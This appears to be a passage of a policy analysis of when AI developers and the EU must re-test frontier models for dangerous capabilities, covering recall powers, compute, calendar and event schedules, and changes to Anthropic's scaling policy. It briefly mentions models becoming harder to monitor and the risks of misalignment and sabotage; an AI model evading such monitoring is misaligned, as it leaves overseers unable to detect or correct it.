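If a signatory to the Code discovers after release that its model has crossed a threshold and it can no longer accept the risks, Measure 4.2 requires it to take appropriate measures before proceeding. It may restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, and it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The same applies even before the model crosses the threshold if the signatory can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

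What these measures achieve depends on whether the developer hosts the model:

| Measure | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Add filters or limit some uses to vetted customers | Changes what every customer can do | Affects only the developer's own service |
| Tighten the licence or terms of use | The developer can enforce it by closing accounts | People who already have copies can ignore it |
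| Withdraw the model | Ends customers' access | Ends official downloads, but copies keep working |
| Warn software makers and other defenders | Gives them time to prepare | Gives them time to prepare, and may be the best remaining option |

A developer that hosts its model can often restrict access instead of withdrawing the model. OpenAI, for example, gives ordinary customers a much more restricted version of Astra than it gives vetted defenders. If OpenAI had discovered the "Critical" ability only after release, it could have moved ordinary customers to the restricted version. That would have stopped them from getting more working attacks, provided they found no way past the safeguards, but they would have kept any they had already obtained.

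Withdrawing published weights achieves much less. It may slow the spread to people who would have used the official download, but anyone who already has a copy can share it. The developer cannot add safeguards to those copies or switch them off. Determining that the model has crossed a threshold then serves mainly to warn defenders and to set stricter conditions for the developer's next model.

Reassessing an open-weight model could even reduce the protection of other models. The Code exempts a model from its security requirements if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is reasonable, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. But if a new test showed that an open-weight model was far more capable than its developer had thought, owners of weaker hosted models could argue that the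 exemption now covered their models.

A developer can make a late determination more useful by delaying publication of the weights. Samwald and colleagues list this as a possible safeguard, along with gradually expanding access based on monitoring. The developer could host the model for three months, give outside evaluators a version without refusals, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming emerged. Until then, it could still withdraw the model. Hosted use would reveal little about what an attacker could do by fine-tuning, so the developer would have to test that separately.

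### The Commission's powers

If a developer refuses to act, or disagrees that its model has crossed a threshold, the Commission can use its enforcement powers. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

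So far the Commission appears to have used only its power to request information. Mondaq explains that if the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

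Much of this would belong in an updated Model Report if the incidents had materially undermined the companies' earlier reasoning. The Commission may have wanted more detail than the reports contained, or the companies may have concluded that no update was necessary. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. According to Cornelißen, the Commission also would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

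Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to support the full range of enforcement, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Relying on self-declaration is at least as serious a problem with modifiers, who work out for themselves whether they have crossed the one-third line.

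A recall order would also have limited reach. The Commission could make a provider stop offering a hosted model in the EU, which would end most European customers' access. It could order the provider of an open-weight model to take down its official copy, but the rules for providers would not cover someone who had fine-tuned a downloaded copy with 10^22 FLOP. If that version proved dangerous, the Commission would have to rely on other laws or national police to deal with whoever was using it.

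## Which schedules are in use, and how would each treat the same model?

Developers cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so it matters a great deal how soon they find out that it has crossed a threshold. That depends partly on the schedule, the rule for when someone has to test the model again. Four kinds of schedule are in use, and most companies and regulators combine them.

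### Four kinds of schedule

A release schedule calls for one decision, when the developer first offers the model to outsiders. California's transparency report follows this pattern.

Under a compute schedule, the developer tests each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) has grown by a set multiple since the last test.

A calendar schedule sets dates for reports and reviews. The EU's Code of Practice requires a new report every six months on a company's most capable models, with some exceptions. The Code also calls for each signatory to review its whole safety framework every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if something has materially undermined the framework. In that review, the company checks whether it has followed the framework and whether the framework suits the models it expects to build and use over the next 12 months.

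An event schedule ties the test to an event, such as an incident, a new tool or a move from research to internal use.

The Code's rule for lighter evaluations uses several of these kinds of schedule. Signatories run them at trigger points defined by, for example, time, training compute, development stage, user access, inference compute or "affordances", which include the tools a model can use. A company could test every three months, at each doubling of compute, at the end of pre-training, before opening the model to more staff, before letting it run ten times as long, or before giving it a web browser. These tests can be automated and need not meet the Code's standards for full evaluations, but a bad result can lead to a full assessment.

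Samwald and colleagues let each company choose its trigger points, which it has to describe and justify in the framework it gives to the AI Office. Two signatories could therefore test the same model at quite different times and both comply.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates one possible choice, for a hypothetical developer. It would test:

- at each twofold increase in effective compute;
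- after each phase of post-training;
- before giving new teams access to the model;
- before giving the model new tools;
- before using it to run significant internal operations;
- when it shows new abilities on benchmarks.

Full assessments would follow the Code's schedule. METR does not recommend the draft as an ideal framework, and it left a blank where a real developer would justify its trigger points. An earlier version, from August 2025, also calls for strong protection against theft before the company develops a model that can do eight-hour hacking tasks. Because this duty applies before the model exists, no test of that model could trigger it, so even a developer with all these trigger points still needs a forecast.

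### Counting the tests in a training run

In the first compute schedules, OpenAI's original *Preparedness Framework* called for tests at every twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic's first policy at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's first framework at every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also called for tests after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, so that a model would still be tested after its compute stopped growing.

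Suppose a developer has assessed a model at 10^25 FLOP and plans a new one at 5×10^26, fifty times as much compute. The run uses compute at a steady rate for 150 days. Suppose also, for now, that the algorithms stay the same, so effective compute equals actual compute.

| Interval | Interim tests (×10^25 FLOP) | Day of the run | Days left after the last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 54 |
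| 4 times | 4, 16 | 12, 48 | 102 |
| 6 times | 6, 36 | 18, 108 | 42 |

The twofold rule produces five interim tests, and each of the others produces two. Because each interval is a multiple rather than a fixed amount, the tests cluster early in the run. Four of the five twofold tests come in the first seven weeks, when the developer has used less than a third of the compute.

The sixfold rule has the latest final test only because of the numbers chosen. If the developer stopped training at 3.5×10^26 FLOP, on day 105, its only test would have been on day 18, 87 days earlier.

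Better algorithms increase the number of tests required. If each operation in the new run achieved as much as two operations in the old one, effective compute would grow a hundredfold and the rules would require six, three and two tests. The developer has to estimate this efficiency gain itself, and has some reason to choose a low figure if a test would interrupt its work.

### How the developers' rules changed

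Anthropic (2026) gives reasons for many of the changes to its policy in its published version history. Under the first version, from September 2023, tests were meant to establish a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed would stay below the threshold even with six times as much effective compute. Tests were required at every fourfold increase, which left a margin of 1.5 times.

A year later, Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to these rules. It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month limit, which it said had allowed better elicitation. Some tests had still left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and Anthropic conceded that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its methods. It judged that none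 of this had posed more than minimal risk.

In October 2024 the company extended the interval between scheduled tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed tests of lower quality. That is a fair reason, since a hurried test may miss an ability that a careful one would find. But the company had overrun the old interval by only three days, and the extension doubled the longest time that a crossing could go unnoticed between scheduled tests.

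On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 that day.

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy around periodic reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, so a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could stop the company's work. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that Anthropic gave up this approach because, if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies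 would set the pace. Anthropic had not yet faced this situation but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also said that it could not yet specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led the rewrite, adds a reason more closely related to timing. It welcomes the end of some old requirements that its author felt were "distorting our safety efforts".

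Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and seems to be the latest. Its timing rules don't use a multiple of compute. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has publicly deployed by a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers a model used only internally if Anthropic has determined that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of the models in earlier reports. Any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research is covered automatically.

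Anthropic will publish a separate analysis, without waiting for its next report, when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It will also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model is riskier, but the policy sets no deadline for making that determination. The rule for internal models covers only misalignment and automated research, so an internal model that became much better at biology would not trigger it.

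*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, notes that the safety goals in Anthropic's new public roadmap are not hard commitments. The reports are a firmer commitment, because readers can check whether one has appeared within six months.

OpenAI now relies mainly on events, such as its safety reviews before internal use and before release. Google DeepMind relies on its alert thresholds. Compute intervals probably lost their appeal partly because developers were getting more of their gains from post-training and longer runs, which are hard to express as a multiple of compute.

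### Two models under every schedule

Two hypothetical models cross a threshold for automating AI research at different times. Model A crosses it in month 5, at the end of the 150-day run described above. Staff start using the model immediately, and the developer releases it in month 8. Model B has a similar history but is still below the threshold when the developer releases it in month 8. It crosses in month 11, when someone builds a new scaffold for it.

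The dates below assume that each test takes no time and finds any ability that is there, which is generous to every schedule.

If the developer decides only at release whether the model has crossed a threshold, it finds A in month 8, three months late. It never finds B, because its decision about B was correct at release.

Compute intervals do better for A only if the developer counts the effective compute added by post-training. At the end of pre-training A is at 5×10^26, and the next test under both the twofold and the fourfold rule is due at 6.4×10^26. If post-training steadily triples A's effective compute between months 5 and 8, A is tested under both rules about three weeks after crossing the threshold. The next test under the sixfold rule is due at 2.16×10^27, which A does not reach before release. If the developer counted only the operations used in post-training, and these were less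 than 28% of the original run, none of the three rules would require another test before release.

The three-month limit partly makes up for this. Under the sixfold rule the last test was on day 108, so the limit would force another on day 198, about seven weeks after A crossed. For B, a developer counting from a test at release would test again in months 11 and 14. It would find the crossing in month 11 if the scaffold appeared just before that test, and in month 14 if it appeared just after. Testing only at compute intervals would never find B's crossing, since building a scaffold uses no training compute.

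Six-monthly reports after release would find B in month 14, but the Code's version of this rule covers only a company's most capable models. A developer that launches a new model every few months may have replaced B at the top of its range by then, in which case this rule would no longer require a report on B, even though B would still be on sale.

Anthropic's reports have a wider reach because they cover every publicly deployed model. At the slowest permitted pace, they would come in months 6, 12 and 18. The month 6 report would include A if Anthropic had recognised the risk by then. If it had done so in month 5, it would owe a separate analysis by month 6 anyway. If it had not recognised the risk, A could go unreported until release. The month 12 report would be the next to cover B, but it may describe the situation up to 30 days earlier, so a scaffold from late in month 11 might not be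 reported until month 18. A new scaffold for a model already on sale does not trigger the separate analysis, which applies when the company deploys a model. Anthropic also does not promise to repeat every test for each report, so a report might include B with its old scores.

An event schedule with a test before internal use detects A in month 5. For B, the result depends on who built the scaffold. If the developer built it, a test before the model gets new tools detects the crossing before customers have the scaffold. If a customer built it, the developer has to learn of the scaffold before it can test the model with it.

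| Schedule | Model A (crosses in month 5) | Model B (crosses in month 11) |
|---|---|---|
| One decision at release | Month 8 | Never |
| Every 2 or 4 times effective compute | Three weeks late, if post-training counts | Never |
| Every 6 times effective compute | Not before release | Never |
| Every 6 times, or three months | Seven weeks late | Month 11 or 14 |
| Six-monthly reports after release, with no earlier test | Month 14 | Month 14, if B is still among the most capable |
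| Anthropic's Risk Reports, at the slowest pace | Month 6 if the company has recognised the risk, otherwise month 8 or later | Month 12 or 18, if it tests again |
| Test before internal use and before new tools | Month 5 | Month 11 if the developer built the scaffold; otherwise when it finds out |
| The Code's combination | Month 5 if the company chose internal use as a trigger point, otherwise month 8 | Soon after the company finds out, or month 14 |

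More tests do not necessarily find a crossing sooner. By release, the twofold rule has called for seven tests of A, two of them during post-training, yet it finds the crossing later than a single test before internal use. The example favors the single test because A happens to cross just as internal use begins. If A had crossed at the start of month 4, on day 90, the twofold rule would have caught it on day 96 and the test before internal use on day 150. Those 54 days would matter for a threshold that calls for safeguards during development or security against theft. But a checkpoint can look weaker than the finished model, so a test on day 96 might miss the crossing in practice.

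For B, the event schedule is the fastest, but it works only if the developer notices the scaffold. The calendar schedule is slower but does not depend on anyone noticing the scaffold.

### The dispute over periodic reports

Industry objected to fixed dates early. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* criticizes a proposal in a draft of the Code that signatories report every six months on whether their safety rules were adequate and whether they had followed them. It calls this "not risk-based" and warns that it would take engineers and researchers away from safety work to produce redundant documents. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's public register of lobbying, identifies the sender as Microsoft's German subsidiary, Microsoft Deutschland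 GmbH, which sent the paper to the economics ministry on 10 February 2025.

Microsoft wanted companies to report when a model's risk profile had changed in a major way. This approach has some force because an unchanged model, used in the same way, probably poses much the same risk in September as in March. If a model gains a web browser in April, it should be tested before September. Anthropic's three-day overrun also suggests that a fixed date can make tests worse.

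The staff time required is harder to judge, because companies do not publish how much work a report takes. If a full assessment occupied 20 people for four weeks, two a year would take 160 person-weeks, or about 3.5% of the working time of 100 safety staff. A large developer would notice that but could manage it. It would be much harder for a company with ten such people.

The final Code partly addresses the objection. It now requires a check every 12 months on whether a company's framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. Signatories must still report on individual models every six months, but unchanged models are exempt, so a signatory with an unchanged model has much less paperwork than Microsoft feared. Samwald and colleagues also accept that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk.

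Microsoft's alternative would miss cases like Model B. A company that reports only after a major shift in risk must first learn of the shift, and when a customer's scaffold causes it, the company may have no reason to look. Periodic testing is useful because it happens whether or not the company has a reason to look. The Code's exemption for unchanged models weakens this protection, since a company could sincerely believe that B had not changed.

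Anthropic's own choices also support a fixed schedule. It kept a calendar, with reports at least every six months, even though it had complained about rushed tests and dropped other requirements from its policy. It also added analyses between reports for models that are much more capable or riskier. Outsiders can check a report's date more easily than they can check whether a company has overlooked a shift in risk.

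In April 2025, Microsoft's *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* objected to a proposal that companies submit capability forecasts and plans for a specific model four weeks after first notifying the Commission. In most cases training would not be finished by then, and Microsoft argued that the result would be a "premature, incomplete, and misleading picture" of the model. It wanted companies to submit the information with the report at release, after post-training and testing. The paper does not repeat the complaint about six-monthly reports.

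Microsoft was right that an assessment at that stage is a poor guide to the finished model. But a forecast can help the AI Office prepare, as long as nobody mistakes it for a test result. If the Office had to wait for the release report, it would have no warning about Model A while the company's staff were using it. In the final Code, the four-week limit applies only to the company's general framework, not to plans for a specific model.
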